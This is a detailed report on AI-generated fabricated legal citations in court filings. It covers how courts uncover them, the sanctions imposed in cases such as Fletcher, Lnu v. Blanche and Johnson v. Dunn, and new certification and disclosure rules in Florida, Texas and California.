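The researchers tried out the method by writing three answers to each of six questions: a standard rule with a real source, a refusal, and a carefully limited answer. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and relevance, but five of the six standard answers lacked warrant. Because they chose the questions to produce such failures, the trial shows that the tests can give different results, not how often real products fail. They accept that their proposal would be less urgent if warrant scores rarely changed products' rankings or apparent main weaknesses.

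Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, or half an hour to an hour per question. But looking up a citation takes seconds and needs no expert. It would also catch something in most of the filings that get people into trouble, because most still contain a fabricated case.

Another objection is that lawyers often disagree about what a decision supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label such questions unsettled. They would also accept an argument for changing the law, as long as it describes the current law accurately and doesn't hide contrary decisions. Rule 11 also allows such arguments.

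The expense of careful testing is easier to justify for comparing products than for checking every brief, because one test can help thousands of buyers. Software can run the cheap checks on every citation in a filing and leave the rest of the warrant test to the signer.

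## How courts find false citations and decide on the penalty

The opposing lawyers read a brief to answer it, and the judge reads it to decide the case. If one of them looks up a citation and finds nothing, the court will usually demand an explanation. Courts have punished some lawyers more harshly for a bad explanation than for the false citations, although at least one judge has also punished a prompt confession severely.

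### Who notices

Opposing lawyers have the most to gain from checking, and they caught the fake cases in *Mata*. Sometimes a lawyer on the same side notices. Joel MacMull and Steven Feldman represented two of the companies that a toy business had sued in New York over its trademarks, and both wanted the judge to dismiss the suit. As Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, her 2026 decision in the case, MacMull emailed Feldman in June 2025, listing at least thirteen cases cited in Feldman's brief that did not exist and eight real ones that lacked the words Feldman had quoted. He gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief, then extended the deadline by a day. Feldman asked MacMull to check the replacement brief and falsely claimed to have already told the court. MacMull then wrote to the judge.

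Opponents also miss false citations. The government's lawyers did not mention either of the two invented cases in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), and in *Withers* each side missed the other's false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the court itself discovered the AI-generated citations in a Delaware case. Judges usually write that "the court" could not find a case, so outsiders can't tell whether the judge or a law clerk (a lawyer who helps the judge with research) noticed the problem. Charlotin's list has no column for who noticed first, and nobody seems to have counted.

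Exposing false citations takes work even when they are easy to find. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, a family dispute over two trusts, McCool (2026) quotes the passages in which the winning side told the Alabama Supreme Court about its opponents' false citations. The passages come from twelve pages of its brief, where it had to explain that the citation for a supposed Nebraska trust case led to an Iowa criminal case, and that several quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them.

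### What a show-cause order asks

A court can move from accusation to hearing within a week. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prisoner, Frankie Johnson, sued the state's former prisons commissioner. On May 15, 2025, Johnson's lawyers told the court that two motions by the opposing law firm, Butler Snow, contained five doubtful citations. The judge, Anna Manasco, searched for each one, found none, and issued a show-cause order the next day, a Friday. The lawyers had to answer in writing by Monday afternoon and appear in court on Wednesday. This timetable comes from her sanctions order, *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025).

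Some courts only ask lawyers why they should not be penalized, but it is more useful to also ask how the errors came about. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit asked two Tennessee lawyers to say who had written their briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. Brown (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations*, explains that these questions violated neither attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential talks between lawyer and client, nor the protection for material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The lawyers never gave a serious answer, so the court presumably still doesn't know whether they used AI. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations. The court ordered them to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs.

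If written answers leave doubts, the judge can question the signer in person. Failla put Feldman under oath. He said he had run his brief through several AI programs, one of which was supposed to check the citations, and suggested that this had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him, partly because his account was incoherent. Feldman admitted that he had never fully checked the brief himself and, when Failla said a quarter of his cases did not exist, put the number at fourteen out of sixty.

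### What a useful answer contains

The Ninth Circuit has said that a lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a filing must tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the kind of error, and disclose how it came about. Quietly replacing a fake case with a real one is not enough, because the lawyer vouched that the fake case existed by signing the filing. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a colleague used AI must admit that too.

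Judges also want to know whether the lawyers' other filings contain false citations. In its supplemental response to Manasco, Butler Snow said it had reviewed filings back to April 2023 in all of Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. An outside law firm investigated in parallel, with 28 lawyers reviewing more than 2,400 citations, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. At the 18 minutes per citation assumed earlier, fully checking that many would take 720 hours. Few small firms could afford this, but checking only that each case exists would take a small fraction of the time. Manasco gave the investigation's results as her reason for not suspending the lawyers from practice in her court.

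Other signers have made matters worse by answering with more false citations. Feldman's response to Failla attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case. Within twelve hours of an order about their fake citations, the plaintiffs in an Oregon case filed a declaration citing at least four more cases that don't exist. The state's highest court dismissed their petition, as OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports.

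Perry Hall, the lawyer in *Ibach*, is the Alabama lawyer described earlier who broke his promise almost immediately. He made the promise in a footnote, where he apologized only for misquoting two law journal articles, not for the nonexistent cases his opponent had listed. Later in the same footnote, he cited one of those cases again, *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association*.

An answer to a show-cause order is probably the only filing in which a judge will look up every citation. The answer rarely needs many citations, since the judge mostly wants to know what happened.

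### Fletcher v. Experian

*Fletcher* began when Robert Fletcher sued the credit bureau Experian and a car lender, claiming that someone had taken out a loan in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had not done even a minimal investigation, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay the two companies about $33,000 in legal fees. Jaffer appealed, and his colleague Heather Hersh signed the reply brief.

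On December 18, 2025, the appeals court sent Hersh a list of 21 errors: 16 false quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. Two of the 21 were about the history of the case. In one, the brief stated that nobody had formally served a Rule 11 request on Jaffer, when the lender had done so at least 21 days before filing the request. A citation checker that only looks up cases would have missed that error.

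Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. When they asked which versions she meant, she named six sources. Elrod describes how the court checked them. Google Scholar has no case summaries. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do, but the judges read the summaries for the cases in the brief and found none of the false quotations there. The last two sources, Casetext and vLex, are AI products.

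Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe that either. Since she described no steps to verify the brief, they concluded that she had taken none. They also thought she had probably used AI to write her answer to the show-cause order.

The court fined Hersh $2,500 in February 2026. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility. An earlier decision of the same court allows a mere admonition for a first, unintentional offense by a lawyer who has already apologized. Hersh could not have met all these conditions, because a judge in another case had found in June 2025 that she had acted recklessly. He had imposed no fine but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to one.

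Before the court fined Hersh, it had thrown out the award against Jaffer because he had not had enough opportunity to defend his investigation. The side that filed the brief with 21 errors had therefore won.

### Lnu v. Blanche

Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two immigration lawyers in California, represented three asylum seekers. Sethi signed the opening brief, which cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real cases.

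Rounds discovered the nonexistent cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called typographical errors. He replaced "Eduardo" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay" with *Lai v. Holder*. The names sound similar, but the volume and page numbers are completely different, and neither decision supports the main point the brief cited it for. Sethi did not mention the false quotations.

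At oral argument in October 2025, the judges asked Rounds whether AI could have caused the errors. He denied three times that anyone had used it. Less than two minutes after the first denial, he conceded it was possible. He also revealed that the person who wrote the brief was not yet a licensed lawyer, and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

The judges looked at other briefs by Sethi and found five more citations to nonexistent cases. One was "Eduardo v. Garland" again, with the same volume and page number. Either someone had copied it from one brief to another, or the AI had produced the same fake citation twice.

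In response to the show-cause order, the two lawyers said that their firm had law school graduates write its legal arguments, and that the lawyers did "not normally vet citations" in the drafts. They said they had not suspected AI use because the firm banned it and told the writers to check their own citations. They accepted that someone had probably used it, apologized, and said they had hired a licensed lawyer to read the drafts. But when Sethi corrected a brief in another case, he again wrote only that it contained "errors", without disclosing that it cited fake cases.

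The judges did not punish the use of AI. The lawyers broke the rules by signing and filing the briefs, and would have done so even if a person had made up the cases. What made the penalty severe was the repeated dishonesty about the cause. The court gave them the following penalties in June 2026:

- Each had to pay $2,500.
- Neither could practice before that court for six months.
- They had to send the order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing lawyer and presiding judge in each of their pending cases.
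- For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury in each filing whether anyone used AI, and with which tool. The signer must certify having reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

The court also notified the California bar. The asylum seekers had won their appeal seven months earlier.

### From a warning to a lost case

The table lists nine cases roughly in order of how serious the outcome was. The counts come from the courts and the press, except the one for *Mendez*, which comes from Charlotin's software.

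| Main outcome | Case | False citations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (Kansas, 2026) | At least 2 | Not known |
| No formal sanction | *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe* (Oregon, 2025) | At least 2 | Took responsibility |
| Fine of $2,500 | *Fletcher* | 21 | Changed explanations |
| Removal from the case | *Johnson v. Dunn* | 5 | Admitted everything within three days |
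| Six-month suspension | *Lnu* | 4 in the first brief | Blamed typing errors, denied AI use |
| Appeal dismissed | *Ibach* | Dozens | Apologized for two, then cited more |
| Claim dismissed, about $110,000 to pay | *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025) | 23 | Refiled without the fakes, explained nothing |
| Default judgment | *Flycatcher* | At least 21 in the first brief | Gave evasive answers, filed more |
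| Indefinite suspension | Arleesha Wilson (Ohio, 2026) | 4 fake cases, 7 misrepresented | Admitted them only at a hearing |

In the mildest of the lawyers' cases, a lawyer at the firm Buchalter had used AI for "wordsmithing". ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that the judge called one of the cited cases "totally fake" and another "almost real". The lawyer took the blame. According to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025), the firm and its client also gave up the related legal fees and promised to educate other lawyers. The judge found these remedies sufficient and did not impose sanctions.

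*Couvrette* took place in the same federal court a month later. Joanne Couvrette had sued her two brothers for $12 million over the family's winery. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed three briefs with 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. When the brothers' lawyers pointed out the errors, he removed them and refiled the argument. The judge called this an attempted cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

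The judge in *Couvrette* struck the briefs, dismissed the claim for good and fined Brigandi $15,500. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) traces the fine to a formula from Lagesen (2025), in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, an Oregon appeal in which a lawyer had to pay $2,000. The formula sets $500 for each nonexistent case and $1,000 for each false quotation. Most of the total in *Couvrette* was the brothers' legal costs of $94,704. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the local lawyer, Tim Murphy, had to pay 15% of those costs for failing to take a meaningful part in the case, though he said he had neither written nor signed the briefs.

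In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts. William Cranford signed and filed the motions without checking the additions. William Lunsford, who led the group, had let Cranford list him on both motions. Lunsford had not looked into the false citations when he asked to be excused from the hearing, three hours after the show-cause order.

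Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power because these were motions about the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 does not cover. She therefore needed to find bad faith or something equivalent, and she found that making no effort to check, despite so many warnings, was equivalent. She refused to give credit for the fact that real cases supported the same arguments, which she called "pure luck", or for the embarrassing press coverage, which Castel had taken into account in *Mata*. She did not penalize the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and responded seriously.

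The Ohio suspension is a weaker example of what false citations alone can lead to. Wilson's case against the city of Cleveland was only one of five client matters in the complaint against her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal judge demanded copies of four cases, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The judge fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her that November.

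### Is candor more important than the number of errors?

The outcomes in the table don't closely match the number of errors. *Fletcher* and the first *Flycatcher* brief involved about the same number, yet Hersh paid $2,500 and Feldman's client lost its case. Under the Oregon formula, Hersh would have owed $16,000 for the quotations alone. The penalty for the opening brief in *Lnu* would have been only $3,000, but the lawyers in that case also could not practice for six months.

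Candor can reduce the penalty. Both appeals courts wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had been honest, and in *Lnu* the dishonesty was a separate violation. In May 2026, a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practicing in the district after the lawyer destroyed evidence of his AI use, according to Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026).

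Candor also matters under the legal tests judges apply. Before ending a case as a penalty, Failla had to consider five factors: bad faith, harm to the other side, whether there was a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected the misconduct, and whether it was likely to happen again. A lawyer who confesses at once does better on most of these factors. The number of errors in a single brief is not a separate factor.

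*Johnson v. Dunn* is the clearest exception. The lawyers admitted everything in their first written answer, and there were only five false citations, but Judge Manasco still removed them from the case and publicly reprimanded them. She believed that small fines had failed to deter other lawyers. A judge who mainly wants to deter others has less reason to reward a confession than one who is considering what this lawyer will do next. Even so, the firm's openness probably saved the three lawyers from suspension.

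There are also exceptions in the other direction. In November 2025, an Alabama bankruptcy judge found that a lawyer had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down" on unsupported arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) describes the penalty as a public reprimand. In Delaware, two lawyers paid $3,000 each, while the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, paid nothing. His smaller role may be as good an explanation for this as his candor.

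These cases can't show whether evasiveness itself leads to a harsher penalty, because evasive lawyers also tend to file more false citations, as Feldman and Hall did. Judges also describe the lawyers' behavior in the same opinions in which they justify the penalty, so a judge who has decided to be harsh may describe an ordinary excuse as a deception. Researchers could test this better by having people read only the lawyers' written answers and rate each for honesty without knowing the penalty. They would then compare the ratings with the outcomes in a few hundred cases, accounting for the number of errors, earlier offenses and the judge.

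None of these judges punished anyone more harshly for admitting to AI use, but several treated denying it as an additional reason to impose a penalty.

### What happens to the client

Courts can punish lawyers without penalizing their clients. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), an Oregon appeals court struck a brief that contained fabricated law and made the lawyers pay the opponent $8,044.25, but it let the appeal continue and gave them 28 days to file a new brief.

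The Alabama Supreme Court instead dismissed the appeal in *Ibach* because the briefs broke its rules so badly. The decision was divided, according to Yellowhammer News' *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*. The court also fined Hall, as WFTV's *Alabama Supreme Court sanctions, fines attorney for AI 'hallucinations' in filings* reports. His clients were appealing a ruling that they had sued their uncle too late. Their case may have been weak, but they lost the chance to argue it because of citations they probably never looked at.

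In *Flycatcher*, Feldman's client lost by default, without the court deciding whether it had done anything wrong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could presumably sue him for malpractice. That only helps if he can pay. In Ohio, a couple won $625,000 in a malpractice case against Wilson over a roofing dispute, and she still owes the money. The people who exposed Feldman may do better, since a New York judge, apparently Failla, later ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

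Even removing a lawyer affects the client. Route Fifty's *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations* (2025) reports that Manasco suspended the proceedings in *Johnson v. Dunn* for 30 days so that the state could find new lawyers. The pause also delayed the case for Johnson, whose lawyers had found the fake cases.

Clients are sometimes at fault too. The brothers in *Couvrette* described their sister as an experienced self-represented litigant who had probably used the AI herself. Neither she nor Brigandi offered any evidence against this, and the judge took that into account when he dismissed her claim. In a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, the client had filed several motions without his lawyer. The court made the client and the lawyer each pay $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and the lawyer another $5,000 for the hallucinations, according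 to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

A judge who wants to deter lawyers without harming clients can order fees, fines or suspensions. Ending the case makes more sense when the client took part in the misconduct, or when the lawyer has ignored every lesser measure and the client has kept him on.

### England, Canada and Australia

English judges rely more on professional regulators. The leading decision is *Ayinde* (June 2025), in which two senior judges heard two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking housing from a London council. Another judge had already ordered her and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each toward the council's costs. She denied using AI, but the senior judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases.

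They found her conduct serious enough to justify proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. They decided against starting proceedings, partly because she was so inexperienced, and referred her to the barristers' regulator.

The second case was a claim for £89 million against a bank. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it, though clients usually rely on their solicitors for research. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was to read the filing. The solicitor apologized, and the court referred him to his regulator too.

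The judges listed the factors that matter when a court chooses its response, including a prompt and truthful explanation, the cost to others and the effect on the case. They also warned that a public scolding would seldom be enough and that the worst cases could go to the police. Candor helps in England, but even a candid lawyer should expect a referral. An American lawyer who confesses early may avoid sanctions, as in the Buchalter case, or may still be punished by a judge like Manasco.

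In Canada, a Québec court fined a self-represented man C$5,000 in 2025 for false citations in *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*. Candor played a more direct part in *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case from the same year. The judge dropped contempt proceedings after the lawyer accepted responsibility, then reopened the matter when the lawyer admitted that her explanation of who had used the AI was untrue.

After a referral, a regulator can restrict how a lawyer practices, as happened in Australia. A solicitor in Victoria had given a family court a list of nonexistent cases and apologized without reservation. In August 2025 the regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years. These restrictions are a heavier burden than most of the American fines, and they probably protect future clients better.

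### When the false citation is in the court's own order

American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, and a busy judge may sign it without looking up the cases. In the Georgia murder case *Payne v. State*, false citations from the prosecution ended up in a trial judge's order. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, from practicing before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court had already set aside a divorce order that relied on fake cases.

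A prosecutor's false citation is especially serious because it can help keep someone in prison. The defense can appeal, but a defendant without a lawyer may not know to check a case that both the state and the judge have cited.

Judges' own staff have also introduced false citations. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In letters released that October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both orders had gone out before the usual review. Wingate had at first described the errors only as clerical. The Ninth Circuit later suspended Sethi and Rounds for a similar explanation. Neither judge paid a fine. Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher* notes that its figure from Charlotin's list excludes hallucinations introduced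 by judges.

Arbitrators, private decision-makers whom the parties choose instead of a court, can make the same mistake. A Québec court annulled an arbitral award tainted by false citations. But courts can usually set aside an award only on narrow grounds, and a legal error is often not one of them. A party who loses in arbitration because of an invented case may therefore find it harder to overturn the decision than one who loses in court.

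A fake case cited in a court order can also mislead people who do check. Feldman told Failla that he verified unpublished cases by looking for other decisions that cited them, and GPT-5 confirmed one of the test citations described earlier in a similar way. Both methods fail if a judge has cited the fake case. Withdrawing the order helps only if the databases remove or flag every copy. Until they do, the safest check is to find the cited decision itself.

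## Whether penalties, filing rules and vendor liability reduce the failures

Judges punish people who sign filings with false citations partly so that others will check their own. Some states have also tightened their rules on court filings, and plaintiffs in two lawsuits are seeking damages from OpenAI for harm from ChatGPT's legal answers. Nobody has shown that any of these measures lowers the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations.

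### What a fine can and can't do

A penalty should deter people who expect it to cost them more than checking would. The table estimates both costs for a lawyer whose AI-drafted brief has 20 citations. It uses the checking times assumed earlier, $200 an hour for the lawyer's time, and the $2,500 fine from *Fletcher*. The 22% is calculated from the lowest rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues measured, and the other percentages are guesses.

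| | Looking up each case | Reading the cases and finishing the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Cost of that time | $133 | $1,067 |
| Chance that the brief has an error this would catch | 22% | 50% |
| Chance that someone notices the error | 50% | 5% |
| Expected fine without the check | $275 | $63 |
| Fine at which the check pays for itself | about $1,200 | about $43,000 |

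On these numbers, ordinary fines are high enough to make looking up each citation worthwhile, even without the bad publicity, but far too low to make a lawyer read every case, because so few people notice when a filing misrepresents one.

Yet many lawyers don't even look up the cases they cite. Most likely they see no risk, either because they don't know that models invent cases or because they think a colleague has checked, as the K&L Gates partner did in *Lacey*. A bigger fine does little to deter lawyers who see no risk.

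### Have penalties failed?

Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better" despite news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and urging from judges. Charlotin's list included 239 American cases involving lawyers at the time, and 587 eight months later. Some of the lawyers had been caught before.

But AI use has grown too, so the rate of false citations per AI-assisted filing may have fallen. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

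At the pace of the first nine and a half months in Demir's October count, 2026 would end with about 1,580 decisions. All earlier years together have 939, so 2025 had at most that many. The rate of listed decisions per AI-assisted filing could therefore have fallen only if those filings grew by at least two thirds in a year. That much growth is possible, but nobody has measured it. If judges and opponents also became better at spotting false citations, the true error rate could have fallen with less growth.

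Better models and search tools would also lower the rate of fabricated citations, so a decline alone would not show that penalties work. To separate the causes, researchers could compare federal districts where a judge had just issued a widely reported sanction with similar districts where none had. They would take random filings from before and after the sanction, identify the AI-assisted ones and check their citations. If the sanction halved the share of AI-assisted filings with a fabricated case, from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 AI-assisted filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With AI used in 18% of filings, that means sampling about 5,000 filings per group. Software could look up most of the citations.

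A different study could test whether a penalty changes the later behavior of the lawyer who receives it. Federal courts often assign cases to judges at random, so chance partly determines whether a lawyer who cites a fabricated case gets a strict judge or a lenient one. Researchers could compare the later filings of the two groups. But if only about one in twenty lawyers offends again, this study would also need hundreds of lawyers in each group, and there may not yet be enough.

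### Reporting every sanction

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and runs an AI company, wants Congress to make courts collect better data. His proposal, which appears in Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), would require the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which manages the federal courts' paperwork and statistics, to publish figures on AI-related sanctions and fee awards.

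The office already publishes yearly statistics on penalties against debtors' lawyers under the bankruptcy version of Rule 11. Roberts would add AI-related sanctions to 28 U.S.C. § 476, which requires the office to publish reports on judges' work. Judges would keep full discretion over whether to penalize anyone.

Roberts hopes the figures will show whether false citations are concentrated in particular courts, whether orders to disclose AI use deter them, and whether larger penalties work better. The figures could help with the first question, but they are a poor way to answer the other two, because a court with few sanctions may have careful lawyers or judges who don't check citations. The proposal also calls for aggregate figures, which can't show whether a sanctioned lawyer files false citations again, and it leaves out state courts.

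The reports would be more useful if they listed each case by docket number, with the kind of signer, the number and kind of false citations, and the penalty. They should include cases in which the judge found a false citation but gave only a warning. Researchers could then combine these reports with random samples of filings.

### Disclosure, certification and existing duties

The two main kinds of court rule on false citations are disclosure rules, which require signers to state whether they used AI, and certification rules, which require them to vouch that someone has checked the citations. A court can also leave its rules unchanged, since Rule 11 and its state equivalents already require a reasonable inquiry.

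| Measure | What the signer must do or vouch for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, proposed Rule 32.3 | Either nobody used generative AI, or a human checked the AI text | Dropped |
| Oklahoma, criminal appeals, Rule 1.17 | A responsible person has verified any AI-written part | Adopted in 2026 |
| Florida, Rule 2.515(d)(2) | "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" | In force since June 15, 2026 |
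| Texas, Rule 13 | "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated" | Preliminary approval, June 26, 2026 |
| California, SB 574 | Disclose AI use; have a responsible lawyer read and verify the citations | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| California, ethics rules | Verify "the accuracy and existence of cited authorities" | Not adopted as of October 2026 |

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit, which later decided *Fletcher*, had three of its judges study the problem. They drafted a rule under which lawyers and self-represented litigants would have had to certify that they had not used generative AI, or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court published the draft and received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Many argued that the rule was unnecessary because anyone who signs a filing already has a duty to be accurate.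 The three judges then recommended dropping the rule. The court agreed, concluding that the existing rules were enough to deter misconduct, and put a reminder on its website instead.

Elrod recounts this history in the same opinion where she describes the problem as getting worse, which makes the decision not to require the certificate look like a mistake. Nobody knows whether the certificate would have made Heather Hersh check her brief in *Fletcher*, though it would at least have forced her to make a statement about her use of AI when she filed.

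Under the draft rule, a signer who didn't know that a colleague had used AI could honestly certify that nobody had, and the rule then gave the signer no duty to check anything. This weakness matters more now that lawyers pass AI text to one another. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) has the same gap, because its duty to verify applies only when someone has used generative AI.

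### Florida and Texas

Florida's statewide rule on court filings addresses the citations rather than the tool used to produce them. Several of the state's judicial circuits had issued their own orders on disclosure and certification, which the Supreme Court of Florida called a "patchwork" in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). The court replaced them with the single rule and barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. Possible penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

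Signers in Florida vouch that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on citations has no such qualification. If the rule is read literally, a signer who checked carefully and still missed a fabricated case has broken it, although the judge may choose not to impose a penalty. It is less clear whether misrepresenting a real case breaks the requirement that cases be "accurately cited".

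Texas would settle that question by naming quotations and holdings. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have signers state that they had reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, whether or not anyone used AI. A comment adds that the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret a case. In appeals, signers would also vouch for citations to the record, meaning the case's own documents. Hersh's brief contained two false statements of that kind.

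The Texas proposal would also make baseless filings easier to punish. At present, a judge has to find that the filing was groundless and that someone brought it in bad faith or to harass. Under the new text, any one of the three would be enough. But before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, the judge would have to try a milder penalty or explain why it wouldn't work. That would give some protection to clients like those in *Ibach*, who lost their appeal over their lawyer's citations.

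The court expected the changes to take effect on October 1. A list of orders from the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) shows no final approval up to September 22, and Demir still described the changes as a proposal in October.

### California

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) without a single vote against it, and the governor signed it on September 30. The statute prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI and includes rules for arbitrators. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* lists the other main duties: lawyers must take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material, disclose AI use in court filings, and keep confidential information out of public AI systems.

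The bill's strictest clause requires a lawyer to have personally read and verified every citation. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports that the bill had placed this duty on "the" attorney responsible for the filing, but a late change made it "an" attorney in the final version. It is apparently enough for one responsible lawyer on a team to read the cases. That is sensible, since four lawyers don't need to read the same twenty decisions. But each lawyer can still assume that another has done the reading, as in *Lacey*, unless the filing has to name the one who did.

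The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* explains that California law, like Rule 11, already treats a signature as a promise about the filing. The statute therefore mainly adds a specific task to "reasonable inquiry", which is reading the cited cases. A lawyer who trusted a colleague can persuade himself that doing so was reasonable, but he would still know that he hadn't read the case.

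The state bar is working on separate changes to its ethics rules at the California Supreme Court's request, made in August 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes a new comment that goes well beyond citations and would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they use for a client. The duty to verify cited authorities, quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes* (2026), would be part of the rule on honesty toward courts. A lawyer who breached it could lose the license to practice, even if the judge in the case did nothing.

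All of these California duties fall on legal professionals, while most American entries on Charlotin's list involve people without a lawyer.

### Do people follow the rules?

The evidence on compliance consists of a few anecdotes. Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance software, cites a press report that the California bar charged a lawyer over AI-related citations and accused him of ignoring a judge's order to disclose AI use. A federal district in northern Texas requires briefs to disclose any use of generative AI. Legal AI Governance (2026), an anonymous website, dates the first known penalty under that rule to October 2025, in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas*. These cases show that some lawyers disobey disclosure requirements and that judges sometimes enforce them, but not how many lawyers comply.

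Researchers could easily check compliance with a disclosure rule by taking a random sample of briefs from a court that has one, running the kind of test for AI writing that Cohen-Sasson used, and comparing the share of briefs it flags with the share that disclose AI use. If the test flagged 18% of briefs after correcting for false alarms, and 2% disclosed AI use, then at most one AI-assisted brief in nine complied.

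Florida offers an unusually good chance to compare the rules. On June 15, 2026, the whole state switched to the same certification rule. Some circuits gave up a local order on AI that day, and others had never had one. If false citations fell in the circuits without an earlier order, but not in similar states over the same period, the new rule probably helped. Results from the circuits that gave up an order would show whether certification works better or worse than the local orders did.

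Disclosure is the weakest of these rules. When nearly every lawyer uses AI, disclosing it does little to help a judge decide which briefs to check. AI use is also hard to define, since the lawyer in Washington, D.C., whose quotations changed had used Grammarly. People who haven't checked their citations have a reason not to disclose, and honest users who do may attract suspicion for work they have verified.

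A certificate about the citations is more useful, but people can sign it without thinking, as they can under Rule 11. It probably helps most when it teaches the signer something. A self-represented litigant who has to tick a box stating "I have found each of these cases on a court's website or in a case law database" learns before filing that chatbots can invent cases, and what to do about it.

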